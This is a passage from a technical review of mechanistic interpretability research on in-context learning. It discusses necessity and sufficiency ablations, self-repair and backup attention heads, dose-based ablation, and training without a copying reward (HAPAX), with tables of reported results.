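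If some gain survives the joint cut, shortcut induction can't be the whole explanation. Demonstrations could still improve how the model processes the query, or a label could pass information to the words of a later text, which the final colon can attend to directly. Also cutting the connections from the demonstrations to the query's text would test the first possibility and part of the second.

Nobody appears to have published this joint cut. The nearest experiment is by Bakalova and colleagues, who used reduced versions of Gemma-2 2B without the connections involving earlier forerunners. When they also corrupted the information passing from the labels to the final forerunner, performance largely collapsed. We would expect this if no other route could replace the labels once the forerunner connections were gone. But the reduced models lacked many other connections too, and the study didn't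 make the matching label cut in the full model, so we can't calculate the interaction between the two cuts. The tasks were also different, and in most of them the answer can't be copied from a label in the prompt.

### Keeping one route and removing the rest

The opposite of the necessity test disables everything except the proposed circuit. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) applies both tests to syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium, replacing attention heads with their average outputs.

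They call a circuit necessary if removing it lowers performance at all. By that standard, the label-to-query connections in Llama 3 8B would count as necessary, even though 43% of the gain remains without them. Sufficiency is much harder to show, because the circuit alone has to match the original model.

A failed sufficiency test is hard to interpret because the experimenter has replaced most of the model. The circuit may be incomplete, or the substitutes may have given the remaining components inputs that never occur in normal use. A successful test is more informative, but it shows only that the circuit can work without the parts the experimenter removed. Kim and colleagues, for example, leave the MLPs in place, so their circuit is sufficient only together with the MLPs.

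Bakalova and colleagues ran this kind of test on few-shot prompts. They described Gemma-2 2B as a set of connections between positions in the prompt, treating each text, label and separator as one position. They replaced every connection outside the circuit with its counterpart from a prompt of random words, as in their test of the separators, and took the model's output as the circuit's answer.

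They started with a circuit that has only three kinds of connection: from each demonstration's text to its label, from the labels to the final forerunner, and from the query's text to the final forerunner. They call it the "parallel" circuit because it processes each demonstration separately. It contains the main steps of the circuit that Cho and colleagues propose, so it is not a bypass, although the text reaches the label directly instead of through a colon.

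They then looked for the simplest circuit that recovers about 90% of the full model's accuracy on each task. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations.

| Task | Full model | Demonstrations processed separately | Chosen circuit | Connections added between examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | 96% | None |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% | Text to next text, label to next label |
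| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% | Text to next text, label to next label |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% | Text to next text, label to next label |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% | Each label to all later labels |

Only the country-to-capital and capitalisation tasks clearly need connections between demonstrations. Without those connections, the model's accuracy on these two tasks falls to about half its normal level. On the other three tasks, processing each demonstration separately is nearly enough to reach normal accuracy.

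With ten demonstrations, the chosen circuits all reach 90% of the full model's accuracy, though only narrowly for country to capital. Each task had only 100 test prompts, so the 80% accuracy for country to capital has a sampling error of about 4 points, and the true share of the full model's accuracy could easily be below 90%. With five demonstrations, the same circuits recover only 81% of the full model's accuracy for past tense and 78% for country to capital.

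Reliance on these connections also changes with model size. When demonstrations are processed separately, the 2B model keeps 47% of its full accuracy on the country-to-capital task, the 9B model keeps 87% and the 27B model keeps 90%. On capitalisation, the shares are 56%, 16% and 34%. A larger model may do without a route that a smaller model in the same family relies on, or may rely on it more, and there is no obvious way to predict which.

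### What a sufficient circuit leaves out

The country-to-capital task also shows how a sufficient circuit can miss a parallel route. Bakalova and colleagues started from the circuit with 41% accuracy and added one group of connections at a time. Adding the connections from each text to all later texts raised accuracy to 81%, and adding those from each label to later texts instead raised it to 82%. Either group alone restores nearly all the accuracy, so the two are at least partly interchangeable in this reduced model.

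The final circuit connects each text to the next text and each label to the next label, but leaves out the label-to-text connections. Bakalova and colleagues chose the text-to-text group over the label-to-text group because it creates fewer possible paths and is easier to interpret, and they say they weren't aiming for completeness. That choice is reasonable for understanding one way the model can do the task, but we can't infer from it that the intact model doesn't use the label-to-text connections.

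A route can also look unnecessary because the test is too easy. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the present and the past, so a demonstration with one of them fits both copying the word and giving its past tense. Bakalova and colleagues made seven of the ten demonstrations ambiguous in this way. The full model still got 95%, but the circuit without connections between examples fell from 93% to 56%. Adding the connections between neighbouring examples raised its score only to 68%. The circuit needed several more kinds of connection, including some through the separators, to reach 90%.

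The separators matter more here than they did on the ordinary tasks. Removing only the connections that involve earlier separators lowered the full model's accuracy from 95% to 85%. This drop gives some support for a route through the forerunners, but that route may operate only when individual demonstrations are unclear. The sentiment datasets used for Llama 3 8B probably contain some unclear demonstrations, and a further test could check whether the loss from cutting the colons is concentrated in prompts that contain them.

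The model appears to resolve the ambiguity by adjusting how it represents the clear demonstrations, rather than by correcting the ambiguous ones so that "put, put" comes to represent past tense. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information passed from the three clear demonstrations' labels to the final forerunner with activations from a past-tense prompt in which every demonstration was clear. Accuracy fell from 90% to 46%. Doing the same to the seven ambiguous demonstrations did not reduce accuracy. Apparently, the clear demonstrations' activations have to carry information that the others are ambiguous in order to outweigh them.

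### What the label connections carry

Running a circuit alone also makes it easier to test what each connection carries, because the information has fewer other routes to take. In the ordinary tasks, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the label-to-forerunner activations with activations from other demonstrations of the same task, and performance hardly changed. When they used mismatched pairs, such as France with London, the model failed on four of the five tasks. So the connections carry the relation between text and label but not the particular words. The exception was person to sport, where the model kept over 90% of its accuracy as long as the pairs contained some person and some sport.

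They also replaced only the keys or only the queries, which determine where the final forerunner attends, with those from another valid prompt. This made almost no difference on any task. On country to capital with ten demonstrations, accuracy was 80% before and 81% after either change. The model therefore doesn't need to find the demonstration most similar to the query, the essential step in the three-step circuit. Gao and Gao found that keys did matter, but their tasks had arbitrary labels, so the model needed the demonstrations to match each label to its class. In the capital task, any country and its capital are enough to identify the task.

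These results make the 57% share for the label connections in Llama 3 8B harder to interpret. In Gemma-2, most of the strongest function vector heads read along these same connections, so cutting the connections may stop the model from identifying the task as well as from copying a label.

The sufficiency result has two limits. First, the corrupted prompts keep the separators, so the removed connections can still convey that the prompt follows a template. Second, the circuits keep every head and MLP and restrict only which positions information can travel between. Several mechanisms could share one connection, and this test wouldn't separate them.

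### Small models with known circuits

It is easier to check whether these tests work in small models trained on artificial tasks than in large models, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Each prompt contains four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of a fifth pair, and the model has to supply the second token of that pair. It can find that token in the prompt, if the same pair occurred there, or use pairs memorised during training.

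In this architecture, the attention and output weights can be split into 28 directions with known functions. Four of these grow appreciably in training. Three of them form an induction circuit, in which $\alpha$ makes the first head attend to the previous token, $\beta$ makes the second head match the query with an earlier occurrence, and $\gamma$ makes the output layer read out what the second head retrieved. The fourth, $\delta$, maps a token directly to its memorised partner.

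Musat and colleagues removed all the parameters except chosen directions and measured accuracy on two tests. In the in-context test, every token is rare, so the answer can only come from the prompt. In the in-weights test, every token is common but the right pair is missing from the prompt, so the answer has to come from the model's weights.

| Directions kept | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
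|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| $\alpha, \beta, \gamma, \delta$ | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| $\alpha, \beta$ | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| $\alpha, \gamma$ | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| $\beta, \gamma$ | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| $\delta$ | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The in-context column shows a clear series circuit. The three directions together do almost as well as the whole model, but removing any one of them destroys the ability. The three separate losses add up to 2.17, nearly three times the 0.75 that could be lost in total.

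The in-weights column shows that a sufficiency test can overstate how much a route contributes to the intact model's answers. The memorised route scores 0.99 alone, but the whole model scores only 0.22 on the same prompts. This is probably because the induction circuit still retrieves something from the prompt, and on these prompts whatever it retrieves is wrong. Llama 3 8B behaves similarly when the right label is missing and the label connections are intact.

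The interaction formula can mislead on this column too. In the model with all four directions, removing the induction circuit raises in-weights accuracy by 85 points, a loss of −85, while removing $\delta$ lowers it by 4. With both removed, the model has neither route and should be right about once in 80 tries, a loss of roughly 13. The routes conflict, as the negative loss from cutting one of them suggests, yet the interaction is about +94, which would normally indicate strong redundancy. The interaction should therefore always appear alongside the single losses.

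Minimal circuits can also leave out useful parts. In deeper models trained to look up one token and then use it to look up another, Musat and colleagues found a few extra directions that reduce attention to irrelevant tokens and raise accuracy slightly, although the basic route works without them. A search that keeps or discards whole heads would not reveal these directions.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, include MLPs in their two-layer models. The data are sequences that move at random between ten states. Each sequence follows one of $K$ sets of transition probabilities, called chains, and the model predicts the next state. Depending on $K$ and the length of training, they found four circuits:

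- $G_1$ counts how often each state has occurred and predicts from those frequencies, ignoring the current state.
- $M_1$ uses the same frequencies to recognise a memorised chain, then looks up what tends to follow the current state in that chain.
- $G_2$ is an induction circuit. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next.
- $M_2$ recognises a memorised chain from pairs of neighbouring states instead of single states.

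$G_2$ and $M_2$ resemble the two main candidates in larger models. $G_2$ reads the answer off the prompt, while $M_2$ builds a compact task vector and uses it to retrieve an answer from the weights:

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

Here $s_i$ is the state at position $i$, $\lambda$ encodes a pair of neighbouring states, $\varphi_n$ is the task vector, and $\psi$ turns $\varphi_n$ and the current state into a prediction. The circuit needs an MLP before the averaging step. If $\lambda$ just added a term for each state, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs, and the information about pairs would be lost.

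To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues removed one connection at a time, replacing what it carried with its average over a batch of sequences. They kept the connections whose removal changed the predictions most, then ran each resulting circuit alone. Three of the four circuits then needed changes. They removed an unnecessary connection from $M_2$, added a missing one to $M_1$, and made one change of each kind to $G_2$. Cutting connections one at a time therefore gave slightly wrong circuits even in very simple models, which have only 23 connections in total.

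After these changes, the circuits work well in the models used to find them. However, $M_2$, which Gibson and colleagues traced in a model trained on 32 chains, does poorly when run alone in models trained on 64 and 128 chains. Adding any one connection helps only a little, and they had to add many more to recover the performance.

The task vector still works in those models. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the vector from a sequence that followed one chain into a run on a sequence from another, the model predicted according to the first chain. The rest of the model keeps running during this test, so the insertion can succeed even when the proposed circuit is missing connections that the model needs. Inserting function vectors into larger models has the same limitation.

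Gibson and colleagues associate the extra connections with models trained on more than about 94 chains, which learn $G_2$ before they start to memorise. The 64-chain model is below that threshold but also needs them, so something else must be at least partly responsible.

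## Backups and counterweights that appear when a component is removed

Removing an important component may reduce performance only slightly, because later components read the changed residual stream and can shift their outputs to make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. After Cho and colleagues cut the label connections in Llama 3 8B, the model kept 7.68 of the 17.90 points it gains from demonstrations. Self-repair complicates this result because some of the 7.68 points could come from components that did nothing useful until the cut.

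### Name completion in GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence on self-repair comes from a sentence-completion task rather than few-shot prompting. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The prompt has no demonstrations or labels, and the right answer is the name that occurs only once.

In this circuit, earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass that information to the final position. There, three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and write it to the output. Eight backup name movers do the same weakly, and more strongly once the three main heads are removed. Two negative name movers lower the score of "Mary".

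The usual measure is the difference in logits between the right name and the wrong one. The task is useful for studying self-repair because, unlike few-shot prompting, it has a known list of backups, so researchers can check whether a new method finds them.

### Self-repair before 2026

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied models recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to develop backups. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token the model currently favours.

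McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained part of the effect in the name circuit. If earlier layers already favour a name that appears in the prompt, a negative head attends to that name and reduces its score. Without the name movers, there is less to suppress, so the head suppresses less. To measure how much this matters, they compared each later head's contribution to the margin before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$:

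$$\text{share of self-repair}_c = \frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}.$$

The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. That part of the repair is a counterweight letting go. No spare has switched on.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much the head's own output raises the logit of the correct next token, ignoring anything that later components do with that output. Then

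$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablation removes all of it, but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads by resampling and found self-repair in models of several sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and very noisy. The loss of the same head could be barely repaired on one token and more than fully repaired on another, where removing the head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

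One is normalisation, which possibly accounts for 30% of it. Before the output layer, a model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a useful head tends to shorten the stream, so the divisor falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model where no MLP comes after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

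Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is less than half the 0.5 drop expected from the direct effect alone, although no other component behaves differently.

This normalisation effect can't restore few-shot accuracy. Dividing the final stream by a smaller number scales the scores of "positive" and "negative" alike, so it can't change which is higher (ignoring small constant terms in some models). The effect matters for studies that report a single logit or a probability. Ahmad and colleagues, who measured the margin between two answers, attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation.

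The other mechanism is a small set of neurons in late MLPs that partly erase what an earlier head wrote. When that head is removed, they erase less. Different neurons do this on different prompts, which may be one reason the effect is noisy.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed a method to find backups. The experimenter supplies a set of primary heads, here the three name movers, and the method looks for heads that become more important once that set is gone:

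1. Run the intact model on 96 name-completion prompts and record its logits.
2. Remove one other head, record how much the logits change, and put the head back. Do this for each of the remaining 141 heads.
3. Remove the three name movers together and record the new logits.
4. With the name movers still missing, remove each of the 141 heads in turn and again record the change.
5. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

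In symbols, let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits, $z_u$ the logits without head $u$, $z_S$ those without the primary set $S$, and $z_{S\cup u}$ those without either. The score is

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2 .$$

Here $v_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability the intact model gives that token, and $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero, since it doesn't affect the prediction. The subtraction removes the importance a head already had, so a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero.

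The effect that the method has to detect is large. The intact margin is 2.57 logits.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together lowers the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each one separately. About half of the margin still remains, and the model still scores the right name higher on 71% of prompts, so these heads are not the only source of the answer.

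Gong and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking heads by growth gives 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard score computed on the intact model. Measuring the heads' effects only after removing the name movers gives 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. The ranking is less accurate at the top than the AUC suggests, since only four of the eight backups are in the top eight.

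The ranking also depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the sets most similar to the name movers in damage caused, size of the change in the logits, and depth in the model. With the 16 best matches as the primary set, the AUC was about 0.40. Removing other heads that cause as much damage therefore doesn't make the backups more important in the way that removing the name movers does.

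### Why a dormant backup is invisible in the intact model

The proof that intact measurements can fail uses a very simple model. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary circuit is present and 0 when it isn't, and let $b$ be the activity of a backup, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. The support for the right answer is

$$q + (1-q)\,b .$$

While the circuit is present, the backup's activity is multiplied by zero, so ablating the backup or slightly increasing its activity changes nothing, and its gradient is zero. The same is true of a component that appears nowhere in the formula. If the two have the same activity, no score computed for one component at a time in the intact model can distinguish them. Once the circuit is removed ($q = 0$), removing the backup destroys the answer, while removing the irrelevant component still does nothing.

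The proof doesn't cover measurements of how components vary together. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers across prompts. This ranking needs no ablation and reached an AUC of 0.93, almost as high as their own method. However, when they removed its top eight heads, these matched the backups' causal role less well.

The real backups are already partly active in the intact model, where together they add 0.57 logits directly to the margin. This rises to 1.68 logits after the name movers are removed.

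### Freezing a head at its intact output

A head's growing importance doesn't prove that it repairs anything. To test that, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze selected heads, which means forcing each of them to output what it had output on the same prompt in the intact model. A frozen head keeps doing its normal work but can't respond to the loss. The repair it carries is

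$$\text{repair}_u = \text{margin}(S\text{ removed}) - \text{margin}(S\text{ removed}, u\text{ frozen}).$$

Freezing the eight backups lowered the margin by 0.57 logits, while removing them outright at the same stage lowered it by 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02. So a little over half of what the backups supply after the cut is a response to the cut, and they were already contributing the other 0.45 or so. In the terms used for few-shot routes, these heads are partly backups and partly a bypass.

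As a control, freezing eight random heads lowered the margin by 0.27 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The control is not entirely clear, since freezing some random sets lowered the margin nearly as much as freezing the backups did, or more. This may be because a random set can include a negative head, whose response also helps preserve the margin.

Evidence from other settings is weaker. Across twelve tests with different primary sets and prompt forms in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between growth and measured repair averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven. Gong and colleagues also took eight other models of up to 8 billion parameters, removed the top four induction heads on repeated random tokens, and used growth to choose ten more heads to remove. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in every model. But choosing heads by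 a gradient score from the intact models worked about as well on average, and in Llama 3.1 8B choosing the heads with the largest individual effects worked better. Many of the heads that take over from induction heads may be induction heads that were already active, rather than hidden backups.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that an apparent backup is an opposing effect that was already present and is released when a component is removed. Their main evidence comes from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether statements are true or false, without demonstrations. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts.

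In each model, one or two neurons carry between 53% and 57% of the difference between the two verdicts. Call such a neuron the core. Let $a$ be its activation on the statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. If an experimenter sets the neuron to some value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2},\quad \Delta=a'-a .$$

Suppose the neuron has activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, leaving the activation at 6 is a dose of +1, the intact model. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, is a dose of 0 and removes the information about truth. Setting it to 2 is a dose of −1 and gives later layers the signal for a false statement. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −2, which gives later layers the false signal at twice the strength instead of removing the signal.

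Mean ablation usually gives a dose closer to 0, but the dose still varies from prompt to prompt. In the name circuit, mean-ablating one name mover gave a dose outside −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs. With resampling, the dose depends on which other prompt supplied the value. This variation could explain much of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw, since each ablation would have removed or reversed a different amount of signal.

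To measure a later component at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replace its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and see how much of the margin disappears. They fit the affine law, $E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$, to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1. One strong example is a neuron in Qwen2.5 7B. On true statements, its fitted contribution is about

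$$E(\lambda) = -1.78 - 1.16\lambda ,$$

so it pulls the intact model away from the right verdict by 2.94 logits. With the core's signal removed, it pulls by only 1.78. An experimenter who compared the two conditions would see 1.16 logits of apparent repair from a neuron that never helped.

The core could affect 81 downstream directions (single neurons or similar small units), and 68 of them had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, with negative slopes, and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues picked the candidates because their output weights strongly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so this ratio may not hold for other components.

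The lines also predicted results at doses of +½ and −½, which were left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This supports a smooth response rather than a sudden switch. However, a slightly curved line predicted the same points better, and the response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so these results don't show that the response is linear.

Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the size of a component's slope from the weights alone. The slope tends to be steeper when the component's input weights align more closely with what the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.82 across the four models. This fits their view that the connection exists before ablation, although the same alignment predicts a component's effect in the intact model about as well.

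A repeat of the experiment on the name circuit in GPT-2 small used two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the core could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes. Wang and colleagues had labelled five of the seven as backups. One of the negative name movers had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

### Whether both accounts can hold

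Before the ablation, a dormant backup should contribute almost nothing to the answer, whereas a counterweight in the strict sense should make the answer less likely.

Both a backup and a counterweight can produce a negative slope. The fully dormant backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues contributes $1-q$, which has a slope of −1. It is therefore a counterweight by the definition Ahmad and colleagues use, although it never opposes the answer. The table extends the invented example in which the main circuit adds 10 logits and one other component responds. The last column gives the effect of freezing that component at its pre-cut output once the main circuit has been cut.

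| Component | Intact | After the cut | own | γ | Change in margin if frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass route | +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | +4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Counterweight | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Relay | +4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |

Telling a backup from a counterweight requires measuring the component's contribution at a known dose, most simply in the intact model. The slope and the freezing test do not separate the two.

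The data from Gong and colleagues support Ahmad and colleagues on the shape of the response. When they scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the average performance drop from removing a backup grew from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 logits. These increases are almost equal, so nothing suggests that the backups respond only after the name movers fail.

The evidence suggests that removing the name movers both increases support for the right name and reduces opposition to it. The direct contribution of the eight backups, which already helped a little, rose by 1.11 logits, from +0.57 to +1.68. The other 133 heads had opposed the right name on balance. Their contribution rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39, and about two thirds of that change was the opposition disappearing. The 39% that McDougall and colleagues attributed to the two negative heads also suggests that reduced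 opposition plays a part.

The two studies disagree about some individual heads. Gong and colleagues' example of a dormant backup is head 6 in layer 10, whose direct contribution rises from +0.07 to +0.21. For the same head, Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. They used two name movers instead of three, swapped the heads' outputs instead of zeroing them, and measured a total effect instead of a direct one. The results therefore don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that whether a head counts as a backup can depend on how one removes the primary heads.

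### Bypass or response in a few-shot test

There is some reason to expect self-repair in few-shot prompting too. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, argue that it arises when separate parts of a text give evidence about the same hidden variable, because different components then learn to estimate it from different parts. Demonstrations fit this description well, since each one is separate evidence about the task. But their theorem is probably too strong, because it implies that removing one such component doesn't lower the right token's score on average, whereas Rushing and Nanda found that repair is usually incomplete.

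For the label cut in Llama 3 8B, a pure counterweight can't explain the 7.68 points that remain, because it contributes nothing after the cut. It could only make the 10.22-point loss smaller than the label connections' real contribution. The remaining points must come from components that help after the cut: a bypass, a backup or, as with the name circuit's backups, something that is partly both.

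The freezing test could distinguish a bypass from backups on the sentiment prompt. An experimenter would record the output of every head and MLP at the final colon in the intact model, cut the label connections, and then repeat the cut with one small group of components frozen at their recorded outputs. Freezing the components that supply the surviving preference for "positive" would remove that preference if they are backups and change nothing if they are part of a bypass.

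Freezing everything at once would be simpler but misleading. Some later components pass on label information from the label-reading heads. If those components are frozen, they keep supplying the information that the ablation was meant to remove, so the model could look almost undamaged.

Another difficulty is that the cut applies to connections, and one head may read both the labels and the query's review, so freezing the whole head would undo the cut. The experimenter would instead have to hold the head's attention weights on the non-label tokens, and those tokens' values, at their intact levels and leave out the label term.

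A graded cut would provide a second check. In a two-class task, each prompt can be paired with a copy that swaps "positive" and "negative" in every demonstration. Feeding the final colon a mixture of the label values from the two prompts would give doses from +1 to −1. At a dose of 0, the label words would still be available, but nothing would indicate which one goes with good reviews. A bypass that does not depend on the demonstrations' labels would contribute the same amount at every dose, while backups and counterweights would contribute more as the dose fell. As with joint cuts, the measure should be the margin between the labels.

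Neither Gong and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues applied their tests to few-shot prompts. Olsson and colleagues used a partial version for in-context learning, removing heads while holding later attention patterns fixed. However, they measured token loss, and MLP outputs and the values that heads copy can still change when attention patterns are fixed.

Conditional co-ablation would be particularly useful in the dispute over induction heads and function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, they deliberately spared the top function vector heads, the obvious candidates to compensate. The small drop they saw could mean that induction heads do little for few-shot accuracy, or that function vector heads compensated. An experimenter could test this by measuring the effect of removing function vector heads, first with induction heads present and then with them removed.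 If the effect is larger without induction heads, and if removing induction heads lowers accuracy more when function vector heads are frozen at their outputs from the intact model, then the original ablation understated what induction heads do in that model.

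## Tests that change training instead of the finished model

An ablation shows what a finished model relies on, but not whether the model could have learned the task another way, because the remaining parts were never trained without the removed one. To find out, an experimenter has to change the training and see whether the ability still develops.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, tested the same three attention heads both in a trained model and during training. They trained small transformers, with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, to label images of handwritten characters using examples in the prompt. When they removed heads 1, 4 and 7 of the first layer around the peak of in-context learning, performance on the task fell to chance. They then trained the model again from the same starting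 weights with those heads switched off throughout, and in-context learning still emerged without them, only slightly later.

The same gap affects the dispute over induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that these heads are an early version of function vector heads. If so, a finished model might be able to learn in context without induction heads only because they had already helped function vector heads form during training.

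### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing the direct reward for copying. A language model normally learns by reducing its average loss over all the tokens in its training text. They left out every token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning that the same pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the context window:

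$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some}\ 1<i<j\,\}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{U}}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of omitted positions and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all the others. If "Ada Lovelace" appears twice in a text and each name is one token, the second "Lovelace" doesn't count towards the loss, but it stays in the model's input. The method's name, HAPAX, comes from the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

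The main models have 1 billion parameters and were trained on 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX omitted 31.7% of those tokens from the loss. A stricter version also omitted tokens when the earlier pair was only similar, raising the share to 52.5%.

To measure copying, the team gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24 and checked whether the models produced the 25th. At the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower with HAPAX than in an ordinary model, and 89% lower with the stricter version. Omitting the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. After 5,000 steps, the random-omission control scored 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. Induction heads were also weaker with HAPAX. Only one head exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80% at some point in training, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model.

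The few-shot tests covered 34 tasks that the study calls abstractive, meaning the model has to produce the answer instead of copying it. In some of them, such as sentiment, the right label often appears in the demonstrations anyway, so the team ran each task a second time using only demonstrations whose answers differed from the query's. The table gives accuracy with five demonstrations.

| Tasks | Number | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
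|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and meanings, such as past tense | 4 | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation into English | 8 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Knowledge, such as country to capital | 11 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Letters, such as capitalisation | 8 | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Whole sentences, such as sentiment | 3 | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All | 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

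On the ordinary prompts, 22 tasks showed a significant difference, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them. With the answer excluded, HAPAX did better on 26 of 28. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. On the ordinary prompts, HAPAX scored 25.2% and the ordinary model scored 23.0%. With the answer excluded, HAPAX scored 30.3% and the ordinary model scored 18.4%. The stricter 1-billion-parameter version did worse overall, at 10.9% and 12.8%.

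So few-shot learning of this kind can develop with much weaker copying. As expected, accuracy fell sharply on tasks whose answer is in the query. When the task was to pick the first of three words, accuracy was 94.9% in the ordinary model and 19.1% with HAPAX.

The HAPAX loss stops rewarding copying but also lets the model reduce its loss by avoiding earlier continuations, so the results do not show that induction heads hold a model back. When the current token has occurred before, the loss counts the next token only if it has never followed that token in the window. Six of the model's ten strongest prefix-matching heads lower the score of the token they would be expected to copy. This suits a few-shot prompt that excludes the answer from its examples very well, because the right answer has never followed the token before it.

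The sentiment results fit this explanation. When the demonstrations lacked the right label, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, presumably because it copied the wrong label, while HAPAX's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. Avoiding repetition may also explain some of HAPAX's lead on past tense and translation, where answers rarely repeat.

The timing is better evidence about development. In two extra training runs, both kinds of model scored below 3% until step 3,000 when the answer was excluded, then improved together. The ordinary model's token-loss difference had already peaked by step 1,600, while the HAPAX model's never made the same jump. Function vector heads also formed under HAPAX, and removing them did more damage than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Function vector heads and few-shot learning therefore do not require an abrupt rise of induction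 heads. Some induction remained, so a version of the conjecture in which induction heads develop more slowly could still be true.

### Whether the ordinary model uses the same route

A model with altered training may not use the same route as an ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues found some evidence of a difference when they removed previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with the information they match on. Removing the top two brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero. The damage was smaller in the HAPAX model and smaller still in the stricter version.

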